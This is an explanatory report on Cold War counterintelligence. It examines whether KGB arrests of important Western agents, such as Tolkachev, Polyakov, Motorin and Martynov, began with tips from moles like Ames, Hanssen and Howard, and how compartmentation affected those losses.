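# How the KGB caught Western spies by penetrating Western intelligence services

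## The services involved and the ways a spy can be exposed

During the Cold War, the American and British intelligence services recruited officials inside the Soviet Union and its allied states. These people photographed documents, reported on weapons and military plans, and often named Soviet-bloc spies in the West. They are usually called "Western spies", though most were Soviet citizens and quite a few were officers of Soviet intelligence. Intelligence services use the word "agent" for someone who secretly gives them information without being on their staff. The staff member who recruits and meets an agent is called a case officer.

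The KGB opened letters, followed foreigners and kept informers in offices and barracks, yet some of these agents lasted for years. Adolf Tolkachev, an electronics engineer at a Moscow research institute, gave the CIA secrets of Soviet military aviation for more than seven years while living about 400 metres from the American embassy, according to *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003). The KGB arrested him in June 1985.

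### The claim

One testable hypothesis is that most of the important Soviet-bloc agents of Western services who were caught first came to the KGB's notice through a mole in a Western service rather than through internal surveillance. A mole is a staff member of an intelligence service who secretly works for a hostile one. Internal surveillance is a state's monitoring of its own officials and of foreigners on its soil, including tailing, bugging, informers, vetting and controls on documents.

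An agent counts as "important" only if the Western service itself ranked the agent among its best at the time. Otherwise, anyone could defend the claim by calling the counterexamples unimportant. "Caught" excludes agents who escaped or died undetected, so the claim doesn't cover what share of all agents the KGB found. "Most" means more than half. Even if surveillance of Soviet officials didn't expose most of these agents, it doesn't follow that moles did, because the KGB could have learned most of the names another way, such as from a bug in an embassy.

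Former staff can also expose spies. The CIA trained Edward Lee Howard for a posting in Moscow, told him about some of its agents there, and dismissed him in 1983. He apparently began selling what he knew in 1985, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recounts in *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). Although he was no longer on the staff by then, it seems reasonable to count him with the moles, since the KGB got the same information from him as it would have got from a serving officer. Readers who disagree can subtract his cases from the total.

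### Who watched whom

The KGB combined jobs that Western countries give to separate agencies. Its First Chief Directorate ran spies abroad, so it dealt with a mole in Washington or London. The Second Chief Directorate handled counterintelligence (finding, stopping and misleading foreign spies) inside the Soviet Union. One of its departments dealt with the Americans in Moscow, and a section of that department dealt with operations run from the US embassy, as Orleans (2025) describes in *Beautiful in Another Context*, a study of a KGB deception operation. The Third Chief Directorate did counterintelligence in the armed forces. When the First Chief Directorate bought a spy's name in Washington, it therefore had to pass the name to a branch that could act on it inside the Soviet Union.

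The armed forces also had their own intelligence service, the GRU, which was separate from the KGB and competed with it. But the KGB was responsible for the GRU's security. In the declassified CIA article *Career Trainee Program, GRU Style*, Framingham pieced together how this worked up to the early 1960s from several Soviet sources. The KGB and the Communist Party's Central Committee each investigated every candidate for the GRU's staff college. Relatives abroad, a criminal record in the family or parents from the wrong class would probably get a candidate rejected. The KGB also had informers among the students, and its monitors warned students to avoid restaurants that foreigners used. GRU officers resented the KGB's vetting and surveillance.

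Yet two of the most valuable agents the West had, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky and General Dmitri Polyakov, were GRU officers. Their cases are only weak evidence that the vetting was ineffective, because nobody can count the would-be agents it kept out or frightened off.

The CIA's Soviet and East European Division (SE Division) ran the agents from the Soviet bloc. A small counterintelligence branch within the division checked whether each case was genuine and whether the KGB had found out about it. According to the Senate committee's account, the head of the branch needed access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers anywhere in the world to do this. Aldrich Ames headed the branch in the mid-1980s and sold the agents' names to the KGB.

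The FBI leads counterespionage inside the United States. Its Soviet squads, chiefly in New York and Washington, watched Soviet diplomats and tried to recruit them. Robert Hanssen, another mole, spent most of his career in this work, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003). Britain has a similar division of labor, with MI6 running agents abroad and MI5 looking for foreign spies at home.

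The CIA had to coordinate its approaches to Soviet officials in America with the FBI, and it ran Penkovsky jointly with the British. An agent's name could therefore be in the files of two or three services, and a mole in any of them could betray him. Ames told the court that he had betrayed nearly all the Soviet agents he knew of, including those of "other American and foreign services".

### How an agent was recruited and run

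Case officers did persuade some reluctant Soviet officials to spy, but many of the CIA's best agents volunteered, as Royden, a former senior CIA counterintelligence official, points out. Volunteers could take months or years to establish contact. Penkovsky gave letters to two American students, a British businessman and a Canadian businessman over several months before another British businessman, Greville Wynne, opened a channel for him. Tolkachev first approached the CIA's Moscow chief at a petrol station in January 1977, but didn't have his first proper meeting with a case officer until New Year's Day 1979.

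The CIA hesitated because of dangles, false volunteers whom the KGB sent to be recruited. If a dangle got as far as a meeting, the KGB learned which "diplomats" were CIA officers and how they worked, and Moscow could then expel them. For this reason, headquarters repeatedly turned Tolkachev away, even after its officer in Moscow had begun to believe he was genuine.

Western services could meet agents more easily abroad, where the KGB did not control the streets, though a Soviet attaché in New York or a European capital still had KGB colleagues to worry about. All of Penkovsky's substantive meetings took place in the West, on trips he made with Soviet delegations. Agents were in more danger once their posting ended and they went home, where the KGB could arrest them whenever it chose. One CIA agent stationed in Europe went to Moscow on leave in August 1985 and never returned to his post.

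Inside Moscow, case officers normally avoided meeting their agents. They used dead drops, hiding places where one side leaves a package and the other collects it later. Tolkachev's first spy camera reached him inside a dirty mitten. When a "wrong number" call came to his flat, he knew from the name the caller asked for which of three drops to visit or whether to come to a meeting an hour later. Before each drop, call or meeting, the case officer spent a long time moving about the city on plausible errands, checking whether anyone was following. If someone was, he called off the operation, finished the errands and went home.

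Orleans puts the practical limit for a face-to-face meeting in Moscow at about four to seven minutes. Tolkachev, an unusual case, disliked dead drops and argued that they were no safer than meetings, since the case officer had to shake off surveillance either way. The CIA came to agree. His first meeting lasted 40 minutes and his second 15, and after 1979 he had just over twenty more in five years.

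If each of those twenty meetings had lasted as long as the first, which is a generous assumption, a surveillance team could have seen the two men together for about thirteen hours in five years. Tolkachev took other risks, above all when he photographed documents at work and at home. But on any working day, someone with access to a file that named him could have decided to sell the information.

KGB surveillance made this second risk worse. No case officer in Moscow could know in advance whether he would be followed on a given evening, so the CIA had to brief several officers on each case so that one could get through. This weakened compartmentation, the practice of limiting each secret to the few people who need it. The Second Chief Directorate may therefore have helped catch agents its own teams never spotted, because it forced the CIA to tell more people about them.

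### The ways a spy can be exposed

*Treason 101*, an American government security guide, lists four ways spies are detected: sources inside the foreign service that runs them, routine monitoring, a tip from a friend or spouse, and their own mistakes. The guide is about American traitors, but its list applies equally well to Soviet ones. The list is too coarse for this report because its first item combines moles with defectors and it leaves out bugs and taps.

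- A mole can hand over a name, or a bundle of cables from which the name is plain. He can also go on reporting, and tell the KGB whether his own service has begun to suspect a leak. Western professionals value this route as highly as the KGB did. James Olson, a former head of CIA counterintelligence, puts taking the offensive first among his rules, by which he means penetrating the other service and running double agents against it, The Washington Times (2019) noted in a review of his book. (A double agent appears to serve one service while another controls him.)

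- A defector goes over to the other side and leaves his country. He brings what he remembers or can carry, and his old service knows at once that he has gone and can start warning people. Defectors from East to West mattered more than the reverse. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who came over in August 1985, supplied the clue that led the CIA to Howard.

- A technical penetration is a tap, a bug or a break-in that gives one service access to another's secrets without a human source. When its agents began to disappear in 1985 the CIA suspected that the KGB was reading its communications. It ran tests late that year to provoke a reaction, and saw none.

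- Surveillance of the case officer needs no prior idea of who the agent is. The KGB follows the officer until he visits a dead drop or meets someone. The weakness is manpower: the KGB had a great deal of it, Royden observes, but still could not follow every foreigner all the time.

- Surveillance or vetting of the agent starts from the other end, with the official's post, his family, his foreign trips and the documents he signs for. It can come close and still miss. Three letters that Tolkachev sent to the CIA in 1978 arrived with signs that someone had opened them, and whoever it was had overlooked the secret writing on the back.

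- Denunciation comes from a wife, a colleague or a neighbour. In the Soviet Union it shades into internal surveillance, since many of those colleagues were informers already. A fair rule is to credit surveillance when the KGB had recruited the informer beforehand.

- The agent's own mistake might be careless spending or a camera left where someone finds it. Tolkachev's case officer told him at their first meeting that his superiors feared he would throw money around. A mistake exposes nobody until somebody notices it, so many such cases belong to surveillance or denunciation as well.

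### The first lead and the later proof

One case can involve several of these routes, which causes most of the confusion about who deserves the credit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that Tolkachev had been arrested while trying to pass secret materials to the Americans, which on its own suggests that surveillance caught him. But press reports soon named Howard as the man who had given him away. Both accounts can be true, because a tip can provide the first lead and surveillance the later proof. The claim about moles concerns only the first lead, meaning whatever made the KGB look at this person rather than at thousands of others with similar access. The KGB gathered the proof afterward, by tailing the suspect, carrying out a search and arresting him in the act.

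The distinction depends on whether the KGB would have had a reason to investigate that person at that time without the mole's information. If it already suspected the person and the mole merely confirmed it, the case is credited to surveillance. If the mole supplied only a partial description and investigators then worked out the name, the case is credited to the mole. If nobody knows which came first, the case should count for neither, because otherwise people could assign every unexplained arrest to whichever theory they already prefer.

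Two moles may also have named the same man. On 13 June 1985 Ames handed the KGB documents identifying more than ten agents. That same day the KGB broke up a planned meeting in the Soviet Union between a CIA officer and one of those agents. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Howard is presumed to have already alerted the KGB to this agent, so Ames's betrayal probably did not lead to his capture. Even when a mole confesses to passing a name, the KGB may already have had it.

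Evidence from the Soviet side leans the other way. Orleans writes that from at least 1986 the KGB fed the CIA two false explanations for its losses: a technical penetration of the CIA's Moscow station, and the skill of the Second Chief Directorate, aided by clumsy American tradecraft. Both were meant to stop the CIA from looking for a mole, so a KGB officer's story of brilliant detective work is weak evidence without independent support.

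For a while, the CIA reached a similar explanation on its own. A senior official who reviewed the lost cases in 1986 concluded that each failure could be explained by problems visible in that case. That may have been true of each case taken alone, but any operation that runs for years in a hostile capital will have some slip in its file, and an investigator who looks for one after an arrest will find it. The CIA's Inspector General later said that the rate of the losses pointed to more than coincidence.

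Published work is of limited help in sorting this out. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, remarked that little had been written about traitors as a class. The Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Of Moles and Molehunters* (1993), a survey by the retired CIA officer Cleveland Cram, left out some books as disreputable even by the "generally low standards" of the field. The official inquiries into Ames and Hanssen are much better, since their investigators could read the files and question the moles. But these inquiries were set up to explain what the two traitors had done, so agents whom the KGB found by its own efforts had no obvious place in them.

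## How moles in Western services obtained the names of agents

An agent in Moscow might meet two or three CIA officers in his life, but far more people knew about him. Each meeting produced cables to headquarters. A desk officer read them and planned the next meeting. Other staff turned the agent's information into reports, the counterintelligence branch checked for signs that the KGB controlled him, and clerks filed the paperwork. Ames had started out as one of those clerks. According to the CIA Inspector General, he spent five years in the 1960s reading, coding and filing documents on secret operations against an East European target while he studied for a degree.

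The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports that a joint CIA and FBI team in 1991 identified 198 CIA employees who had had access to the cases lost in 1985 and 1986. The count excludes anyone at the FBI or in a friendly service. If, for illustration, each employee had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of turning traitor, the chance of at least one traitor would be about 18% among 198 people and 2% among 20. Better vetting would lower both figures, but the larger group would still be riskier.

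### Ames and the counterintelligence branch

In September 1983, after a poor tour in Mexico City, Ames took over the SE Division's counterintelligence branch, which had access to Soviet cases worldwide. Thompson (2026) recalls in *Aldrich Ames and Me* that he had been in line for the job, and that the supervisor told him he knew Ames and didn't know Thompson.

Thompson's office was next to Ames's. When he looked in, he would see Ames with his feet on the desk, reading the file on a Russian who had spied for the CIA inside the KGB or the GRU, with a stack or two of similar files waiting. Thompson thought nothing of it, since Ames had permission to read them and the summer of 1985 was slow. Thompson wrote this some forty years later and gets a few dates wrong, but the official inquiries agree that Ames was allowed to read these files.

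The CIA's counterintelligence staff recommended moving Ames to a less sensitive post because he planned to marry a Colombian citizen, and the head of operations accepted the advice. The Senate committee dates the recommendation to February 1985, two months before Ames first approached the KGB, and found no record that anyone acted on it.

Volunteering to a hostile service is usually dangerous because the volunteer has to be seen near its people, but Ames had an official reason to meet Soviet diplomats. Since March 1984 he had been helping another CIA office assess those in Washington as possible recruits, and both the CIA and the FBI had approved the meetings. This let him walk into the Soviet embassy on 16 April 1985, ask for a diplomat named Sergey Chuvakhin, and hand the duty officer an envelope addressed to the senior KGB officer there.

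The envelope held a note about two or three Soviets who had offered their services to the CIA, a page from the SE Division's internal directory with Ames's name highlighted, and a request for $50,000. Ames believed that the KGB already controlled these Soviets, which would have made the information almost worthless. He chose it to prove that he worked for the CIA. On 15 May a KGB officer at the embassy passed him a note agreeing to pay, and two days later Chuvakhin gave him the cash.

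Ames later said he had meant to stop there. But on 13 June, without prompting from the KGB or any promise of more money, he gave Chuvakhin copies of documents that identified more than ten of the best CIA and FBI sources on the Soviet Union. CIA officials testified that they knew of no larger delivery of sensitive material to the KGB at a single meeting.

Ames betrayed the CIA's agents inside the KGB partly to protect himself. One of them might hear that the KGB had a new source in Washington and report this to the CIA, so he wanted them out of the way before they could expose him. The agents he had most reason to fear were also the ones the KGB most wanted to identify, which helps explain why the CIA lost so many agents so quickly to one mole.

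Ames wrapped the papers, which weighed five to seven pounds, in plastic bags and easily carried them out of the building. In the late 1970s the CIA had begun random checks on people leaving its compounds, but it soon dropped them because staff found them inconvenient. Many of the documents he took over the years were untracked copies, so nobody would notice they were missing. On 2 July, less than three weeks after the big delivery, he went home with his office safe open and received his only official security violation. He later told investigators that the safe had held case chronologies and the combinations to other safes.

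Ames kept passing secrets to the KGB after June 1985. The FBI identified more than 14 meetings between him and Chuvakhin from May 1985 to July 1986, when Ames left for a post in Rome. There he carried shopping bags of classified papers out of the office. He admitted to giving away information on over a hundred Soviet and East European cases during his nine years of spying. He had access to several hundred more, which he may also have passed on but could not remember. Many of these cases did not involve a fully recruited agent, so the totals are not counts of arrests.

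The bulk of paper limited Ames for a while. After he returned to Washington in 1989 he had to use dead drops, which held much less than a shopping bag, and in 1992 he complained to the KGB that it had been "easier to simply hand over cables". Computers were beginning to remove that limit. The CIA Inspector General found that the terminals in his last office, which dealt with narcotics, gave him access to the operations directorate's messages. They also let him copy files to floppy disks, which the directorate had disabled on its own machines. Once he was surprised to find that he could read about double-agent cases he had no need to know about. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, before he could take full advantage of the computers.

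Aldrich Ames admitted that Moscow had paid him $2.5 million, according to the Associated Press' *CIA turncoat Aldrich Ames, who sold U.S. secrets to the Soviets* (2026). He died on 5 January 2026, aged 84, in the federal prison at Cumberland, Maryland (HSToday, *Aldrich Ames, CIA's Most Damaging Spy, Dies at 84 in Federal Prison*, 2026).

### Hanssen and the FBI's open files

Hanssen learned the names of Soviet sources before his job required him to know any. In his first months in the FBI's New York office, he worked on a criminal squad, but any agent could enter the office's closed-file room, and nobody monitored it. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that he spent hours there reading about Soviet espionage and worked out who some of the FBI's most significant Soviet sources were. By November 1979, he had moved to a Soviet squad and volunteered to spy for the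 GRU, and he betrayed General Polyakov and others to it.

None of Robert Hanssen's later FBI posts involved running an agent, but they gave him access to sensitive information. The posts seemed routine, which may be why nobody worried about them. He managed the New York office's counterintelligence database, then moved to headquarters to work on the budget. Because the FBI had to justify its spending to Congress, he saw sensitive information from every part of the Intelligence Division. In 1983 he joined the Soviet Analytical Unit, which gave him access to the FBI's most sensitive human sources and technical operations against the Soviet Union.

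Hanssen had already left the unit when he used what he had learned there. In the autumn of 1985 he took charge of a surveillance squad in New York, and nine days later he wrote to a senior KGB officer. He promised a box of documents and asked for $100,000, of which he got half. He also named Boris Yuzhin, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, three KGB officers whom American intelligence had recruited. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, 2002) contains the text of the letter. Hanssen presented the names as a warning about "certain risks to my security", the same motive Ames gave for his June delivery. Ames had apparently named all three already, so the KGB now had each name from two men who did not know about each other. Cancelling Hanssen's access to the unit's files when he transferred would have achieved little, because he could remember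 the names.

In 1987 he returned to the Soviet Analytical Unit as a supervisor, and he later told investigators that its broad access had made the post "overwhelmingly attractive". Colleagues soon noticed that he talked too freely about secret matters and tried informally to keep the most sensitive ones from him, but nobody changed his official access.

He mostly used crude methods to collect information. He picked up material that crossed his desk, listened at lunch, walked into meetings uninvited, and ran documents through the office photocopier. Before one dead drop, he took whatever was nearest. Another time, he borrowed a top-secret volume on a program for responding to a nuclear attack, photographed it on the back seat of his car and returned it. The commission estimates that he handed over 6,000 pages and 26 diskettes in more than forty exchanges across 22 years.

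From 1995 the FBI kept its case records on a network called the Automated Case Support system. Hanssen, by then the Bureau's liaison at the State Department, could search it from his desk. He ran thousands of searches for material he had no need to see, and looked up his own name, home address and dead-drop sites to check whether anyone suspected him. The system could log all of this, but the FBI reviewed the logs only after an allegation. Most of what he sold in his last period of spying, including information on two FBI sources in Russian intelligence, came from the network. "Any clerk in the Bureau could come up with stuff on that system," he told the commission. Hanssen had an obvious interest in blaming the FBI, but both official inquiries largely agreed with him about its computer security.

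Poor control of files also makes a mole harder to find, because investigators normally start from a list of people who had access. When the FBI learned in 1986 that the Soviets had arrested Motorin and Martynov, it set up a six-person task force. The task force couldn't establish who within the Bureau had seen the two men's files, so it investigated no individual employee. In 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

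### Howard, who never reached Moscow

Howard learned about agents in Moscow because the CIA was preparing him to work there. Officers posted to Moscow had to be ready to meet agents soon after they arrived, so they learned about them in Washington beforehand. Howard joined the CIA in 1981 and studied the cases he would take over, including Tolkachev's. When a colleague failed the training course, the CIA also prepared Howard to service a tap on a communications cable near Moscow. His wife Mary trained to work with him, so she also had secrets to keep.

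Accounts differ on how much he knew. According to one press article, *The CIA Agent Who Sold Out*, he was briefed on most and perhaps all of the Moscow station's operations. The CIA's later reviews were more cautious. In 1988 its investigators were certain that he had known about three of the lost agents and thought he might have known about several more. The lower estimate seems safer, since the investigators could check his training records and interview his instructors.

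Howard could expose agents without a full list of names. David Wise reported in *The Spy Who Got Away* (1986) that Howard betrayed how the CIA contacted its agents in the Soviet Union. If the KGB knew how a case officer signaled to an agent, and roughly where, it could wait to see who responded.

The CIA dismissed Howard in June 1983, after a polygraph test brought out damaging admissions. A presidential advisory board later criticised the agency for failing to make sure that he didn't sell what he knew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-CIA Agent Gets Refuge in Moscow*. The agency failed partly because its Office of Security, which recommended the dismissal, did not know which operations he had studied. The SE Division had withheld those details to protect the agents, so the people deciding what to do with Howard did not realise that he would be more dangerous outside the agency than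 in a harmless job within it. He is thought to have met the KGB in January 1985 and again that May. The Soviets may have paid him more than $160,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Defector's Rewards by Soviets Told*.

### Two earlier cases, Blake and Felfe

George Blake, an MI6 officer, offered to work for the KGB while a prisoner in North Korea in the early 1950s. MI6 took him back after his release and in 1955 posted him to its Berlin station, which ran large numbers of agents in East Germany. He photographed the station's papers for the KGB, and in 1961 he confessed to passing on every important document he could get.

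The number of agents Blake betrayed is very uncertain. Newspapers have usually put it at about forty, and in some accounts all of them died. Blake, by then living in Moscow, said it might have been 500 or 600, but denied that any had been killed as a result. No published list of names supports either figure. The two figures may also cover different groups, because a Berlin station's card index in the 1950s would have included couriers and train watchers as well as a few well-placed officials.

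Heinz Felfe's job was much closer to the one Ames later held. A former SS intelligence officer, he joined the forerunner of West Germany's foreign intelligence service in 1951 and rose to run its counterintelligence work against the Soviet Union, while reporting to the KGB. West German police arrested him in 1961. Accounts generally say he betrayed about a hundred agents, and some give the figure as 94. This figure is probably more reliable than either of the figures for Blake, because it seems to come from West German reviews of the damage. But it is a count of the agents he is thought to have identified, not all of whom were necessarily arrested, since the KGB could also leave an agent in place or turn him.

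These two cases add little to the count of important agents, but they show that the problem existed in two other countries a generation before Ames, and that a traitor in a counterintelligence post was already particularly damaging.

### What compartmentation saves and what it costs

The obvious remedy is to let each employee see fewer cases. An invented example shows how much this could help. A service has 20 agents and a staff of 50, exactly one of whom is a mole. He is equally likely to be any of the 50, and he sells every name he can see. The "expected loss" is the average number of agents lost across the 50 people who might be the mole.

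| Arrangement (illustration only) | Expected loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| One office, all files shared | 20 agents | 20 agents |
| Five sealed groups, each with 4 agents and 10 staff | 4 agents | 4 agents |
| Five sealed groups, each with 4 agents and 9 staff, plus 5 supervisors who see everything | 5.6 agents | 20 agents |

In the last row, the mole has a 90% chance of being an ordinary member of a group, who betrays 4 agents, and a 10% chance of being a supervisor, who betrays all 20. The expected loss is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 agents. Sealing the files reduces the expected loss by nearly three quarters, but the worst case is still the loss of all 20. Ames and Felfe were in effect such supervisors.

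The figure of 5.6 is probably too low, because moles are not spread evenly. Hanssen was drawn to the unit with the widest view. After 1989 Ames offered to set up a group that would review all the CIA's Soviet cases, and proposed himself as deputy chief in Moscow. However, sealed groups can't share staff, so a service divided this way may need more people, any of whom could be a traitor. Even if the groups without supervisors needed twice the staff, and so were roughly twice as likely to contain a mole, the expected loss would rise only from 4 to about 8, still well below 20.

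A service has good reasons to keep supervisors, although abolishing them would be a simple solution. Somebody has to notice when two agents in different groups are recalled to Moscow in the same month, or when three sources report the same false story. If no one may compare the cases, a service could lose its agents one group at a time and attribute each loss to bad luck.

The need to brief several case officers on each Moscow agent further increased the risk that a mole would learn the agent's name. Suppose, again for illustration, that a case officer has an even chance of evading surveillance on any given evening. If only one officer knows the agent, half the meetings fail. If three officers know him, and the KGB follows each of them independently, at least one can get through seven times out of eight.

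If three officers are briefed on each of 20 agents, there are 60 briefings. In a station with six case officers, each would have to know about ten agents, so one mole there could expose half the total, however carefully headquarters had sealed its files. Limiting each officer to one agent would take 60 officers, more than an embassy could plausibly provide cover for. Real stations did not divide the work so evenly, but the need to share many agents among few officers explains how a trainee like Howard came to know about several operations before he had met a single agent.

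Compartmentation also keeps information from people who need it for other reasons, as the Office of Security found with Howard. The CIA Inspector General concluded that excessive compartmentation had widened the gap between that office and the counterintelligence staff. When Ames passed a polygraph test in April 1991, the examiners had not seen a thorough background investigation that raised questions about his spending. At the FBI, criminal investigators were used to sharing what they knew and saw rules restricting information as an obstacle to solving cases. Even after Hanssen's arrest, senior managers lifted some access limits on the computer system he had exploited, because the limits were slowing the investigation of the September 2001 attacks. The commission thought the decision might make good operational sense, but criticised the managers for making it almost without consulting their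 security staff.

In January 1986 the CIA's SE Division restricted its Soviet cases to the few employees working on them, and the new agents it acquired that year appeared to survive. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the restrictions worked, because Ames had begun full-time Italian lessons the previous October and left for Rome in July 1986. The new agents may have survived because he was no longer closely involved in the division's work. The restrictions also did not keep him out permanently. When he returned in 1989, the division's chief wanted nothing to do with him, yet he became head of its Western Europe branch, and nobody could later remember how he got the job. For three months in that post, he could see virtually all of the division's operations in the region.

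## How the KGB turned a name into an arrest and hid where it came from

The documents that Ames delivered in June 1985 identified agents so clearly that the KGB had little detective work left to do. Other tips were vaguer. Western services used codenames for agents in most of their paperwork, so a mole who wasn't working on a case might learn only the codename, a country where the agent had once served, or the subject of one of his reports. The KGB then had to work out the agent's identity from those details.

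### From a few clues to one officer

Suppose a mole reports that the CIA has an agent among 1,500 KGB officers who have served abroad. Over the following months, the mole learns four more facts about the agent.

| Clue (all figures invented) | Officers still on the list |
|---|---|
| None yet | 1,500 |
| He served in West Africa in the early 1980s | 60 |
| He took home leave in the autumn of 1983 | 12 |
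| He had access to a particular report | 3 |
| He has a son of about twenty | 1 |

Each of these facts is ordinary, and many Soviet officials had sons of about twenty, but together they narrow the list because each removes most of the people left by the earlier ones. Eleven yes-or-no questions that each halved the list would single out one person from 2,048. But the clues have to be independent. If the report went to everybody in West Africa and to nobody else, and the KGB already knew the agent was there, knowing that the agent had read it would remove no one.

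The method can also fail. Suppose each of the four clues has a one-in-ten chance of being false, and a false clue always excludes the real agent. He then stays on the list only about 66% of the time (0.9^4). In the remaining third of cases, the list narrows to an innocent officer or to nobody.

The KGB could quickly sort through possible suspects because it already kept records of their postings, relatives, foreign travel and access to documents. Those records made a mole's vague tips more valuable.

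Even a full name could be part of a trap, since the CIA might send a false volunteer to denounce loyal KGB officers. Ames's first approach reduced this doubt because he named dangles (false volunteers) whom the KGB itself had sent to the CIA, so the KGB could confirm that he knew about real CIA cases.

A second source also helps. If two independent volunteers each have a one-in-five chance of naming an innocent man, they will both name the same innocent man less than one time in 25. This calculation fails if the same hostile service sent both.

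### Bringing the suspect home

The KGB could watch and question a suspect most easily in Moscow. If he was serving abroad, it first had to get him home without alarming him, because he could walk into an American embassy instead. Smithsonian Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, We Still Don’t Truly Know Who Betrayed These Spies* describes three of the pretexts the KGB used in 1985, drawing on interviews with two of the agents and the son of the third. All three men had come under suspicion by May, before Ames's big delivery, and it is still unclear who first gave them away.

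Colonel Sergei Bokhan was the deputy head of the GRU's station in Athens and had worked for the CIA for ten years. On 21 May his chief showed him a cable saying that his son was in trouble at military school and suggesting that he take his leave early. But Bokhan had telephoned his brother-in-law a few days before and knew the boy was doing well. The CIA flew him out of Greece within days.

The KGB lured Leonid Poleshchuk, one of its counterintelligence officers in Lagos, back to Moscow with a lie about a flat. His son Andrei badly wanted his own flat, but they were almost impossible to find in Moscow. The KGB arranged for a friend of Poleshchuk's wife to write to her that one was for sale. Poleshchuk took his leave early and asked the CIA for $20,000 to buy it. The CIA hid the money for him in Moscow inside a fake rock, but according to his son he never reached it.

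About two weeks after Poleshchuk came home, the KGB arrested him, searched the family's flat all night and took his wife, his son Andrei and Andrei's grandmother to Lefortovo prison for questioning. Months later the interrogators showed Andrei a sheet of paper on which his father had written "I met Joe". Poleshchuk had known his first CIA case officer as Joe. A court convicted Poleshchuk in June 1986, and he was executed on 30 July.

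The third man, Oleg Gordievsky, had spied for MI6 for 11 years and had just become head of the KGB's London station. On 17 May a cable summoned him to Moscow to confirm the promotion. MI6 had seen no sign of danger and urged him to go. When he got home, he found someone had locked the third lock on his door, which he never used because he had lost the key. KGB officers then took him to a country house and drugged him. When he woke, a general told him he had already confessed and should confess again.

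The KGB ended Gordievsky's London posting but left him free, apparently because it lacked the evidence to arrest him. He believes it was waiting for him to contact the British. He signaled them by standing on a street corner until a man walked past eating a chocolate bar, and MI6 officers later drove him across the Finnish border hidden in a vehicle. The KGB had now lost two of the three men, Gordievsky because it waited for proof and another because he could check the pretext. These losses may have made it less patient with the agents still within its reach.

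### Martynov and Motorin

The cases of Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov show most of these steps. Both were KGB officers who arrived at the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1980 and were recruited there by the FBI. Time's *Victims of Aldrich Ames*, extracts from a book by David Wise, describes how the FBI approached Motorin. An insurance adjuster told the FBI that Motorin had had an accident with a prostitute in the car. FBI officers later watched him trade his official supply of vodka and Cuban cigars for stereo equipment. The FBI used both incidents to pressure him, and he eventually identified every KGB officer in the embassy. It paid him $100 a meeting, later $200, and set aside another $500 each time in case he defected.

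Martynov began working for the Americans in the spring of 1982, in a joint FBI-CIA case. He was less useful at first, but he was young enough to be promoted. According to *Spy Swap*, neither man knew that the other was working for the FBI. The KGB therefore couldn't have learned either man's name by interrogating the other.

Ames named Motorin and Martynov in June 1985. Motorin had returned to Moscow around the start of the year, so the KGB could have arrested him at any time. But Martynov was still in Washington, and if his colleagues had heard about an arrest in Moscow, the news might have warned him. This is one possible reason the KGB left Motorin alone through the summer and early autumn.

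In early October Hanssen's letter confirmed the two names. A month later Vitaly Yurchenko, the KGB officer who had defected in August, changed his mind and walked into the Soviet embassy. His return gave Victor Cherkashin, the embassy's chief of counterintelligence according to the Los Angeles Times (1997), the excuse he needed to send Martynov home. Executed Today's *1987 Valery Martynov betrayed by Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen* (2008) recounts that Cherkashin told Martynov to join the "honor guard" escorting Yurchenko to Moscow. The KGB got both confirmation and a pretext within about five weeks, so it is hard to tell which it had been waiting for.

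Martynov told his wife Natalia and their two children that he would be back soon. The archive record *Martynov Valery* dates his arrest by the KGB to 7 November. Ten days after he left, Natalia received a note from him asking her to bring the children to Moscow. According to Time, she understood as soon as the plane landed that he was in trouble.

Around the time of the arrest, the KGB received another letter from Hanssen. He wrote that he could not send documents about the recruited officers without drawing suspicion to himself, but he suggested what to look for. The Americans had paid them more than they could have skimmed from KGB funds, and the one still active had carried banknotes home on leave in the false bottom of a bag. Hanssen also said he had watched recordings of their debriefings. Such details could help an interrogator persuade a prisoner that denial was pointless.

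The KGB arrested Motorin in November or December. At his trial, the court heard that he had received $20,000 from the FBI and had bought a water bed, which the prosecution treated as a sign of Western decadence. He was dead by the end of February 1987, and Martynov by the end of May. The KGB could use money, purchases and interrogations as evidence in court, so it did not need to mention Ames or Hanssen.

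### Why the KGB arrested so many so quickly

Every arrest made it more likely that the CIA would look for a mole. The KGB could have acted more slowly by leaving agents in place and feeding them false information, transferring them to dull jobs, or arresting them one at a time over several years.

The slow options also left agents free to go on passing secrets, and gave them time to escape. Suppose the KGB knew of 20 agents and arrested one every three months, starting immediately. The last arrest would come almost five years later. Before their arrests, the agents would be free for a combined 3 × (0 + 1 + ... + 19) = 570 months, or more than 47 years. Moving them all away from secrets would help, but the CIA might find 20 sudden transfers as suspicious as 20 arrests.

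The KGB chose to arrest the CIA's agents quickly. "They were wrapping up our cases with reckless abandon," one CIA officer told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. American spy-catchers had assumed that a service with a mole in the CIA would avoid such reckless arrests to protect him, so the arrests seemed to be evidence that there was no mole. This assumption may have helped Ames for a while.

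Ames said that his handlers recognised the danger. They told him they regretted putting him in this position, but believed the Soviet political leadership had felt it had little choice. The committee received this account third-hand, through Ames and then the CIA's Inspector General. The handlers also had a reason to blame the political leadership, because they wanted Ames to keep working for them.

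Still, the explanation is plausible. Some of the agents were KGB officers who might have learned about Ames and exposed him. Once political leaders knew that a group of officials was passing military secrets to Washington, it would also have been hard to defend letting this continue for years to protect a source. Without Soviet records of the decision, nobody can say how much each reason mattered.

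### The cover stories

Howard was a convenient person for the KGB to blame. Ames was one of the officers who questioned Yurchenko, and he told the KGB everything Yurchenko said, so the KGB knew that the CIA had already found one traitor. Howard fled on 21 September. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the KGB appears to have spread word among its own staff from October that he was mainly responsible for the losses. Any CIA source inside the KGB might hear this and report it in good faith.

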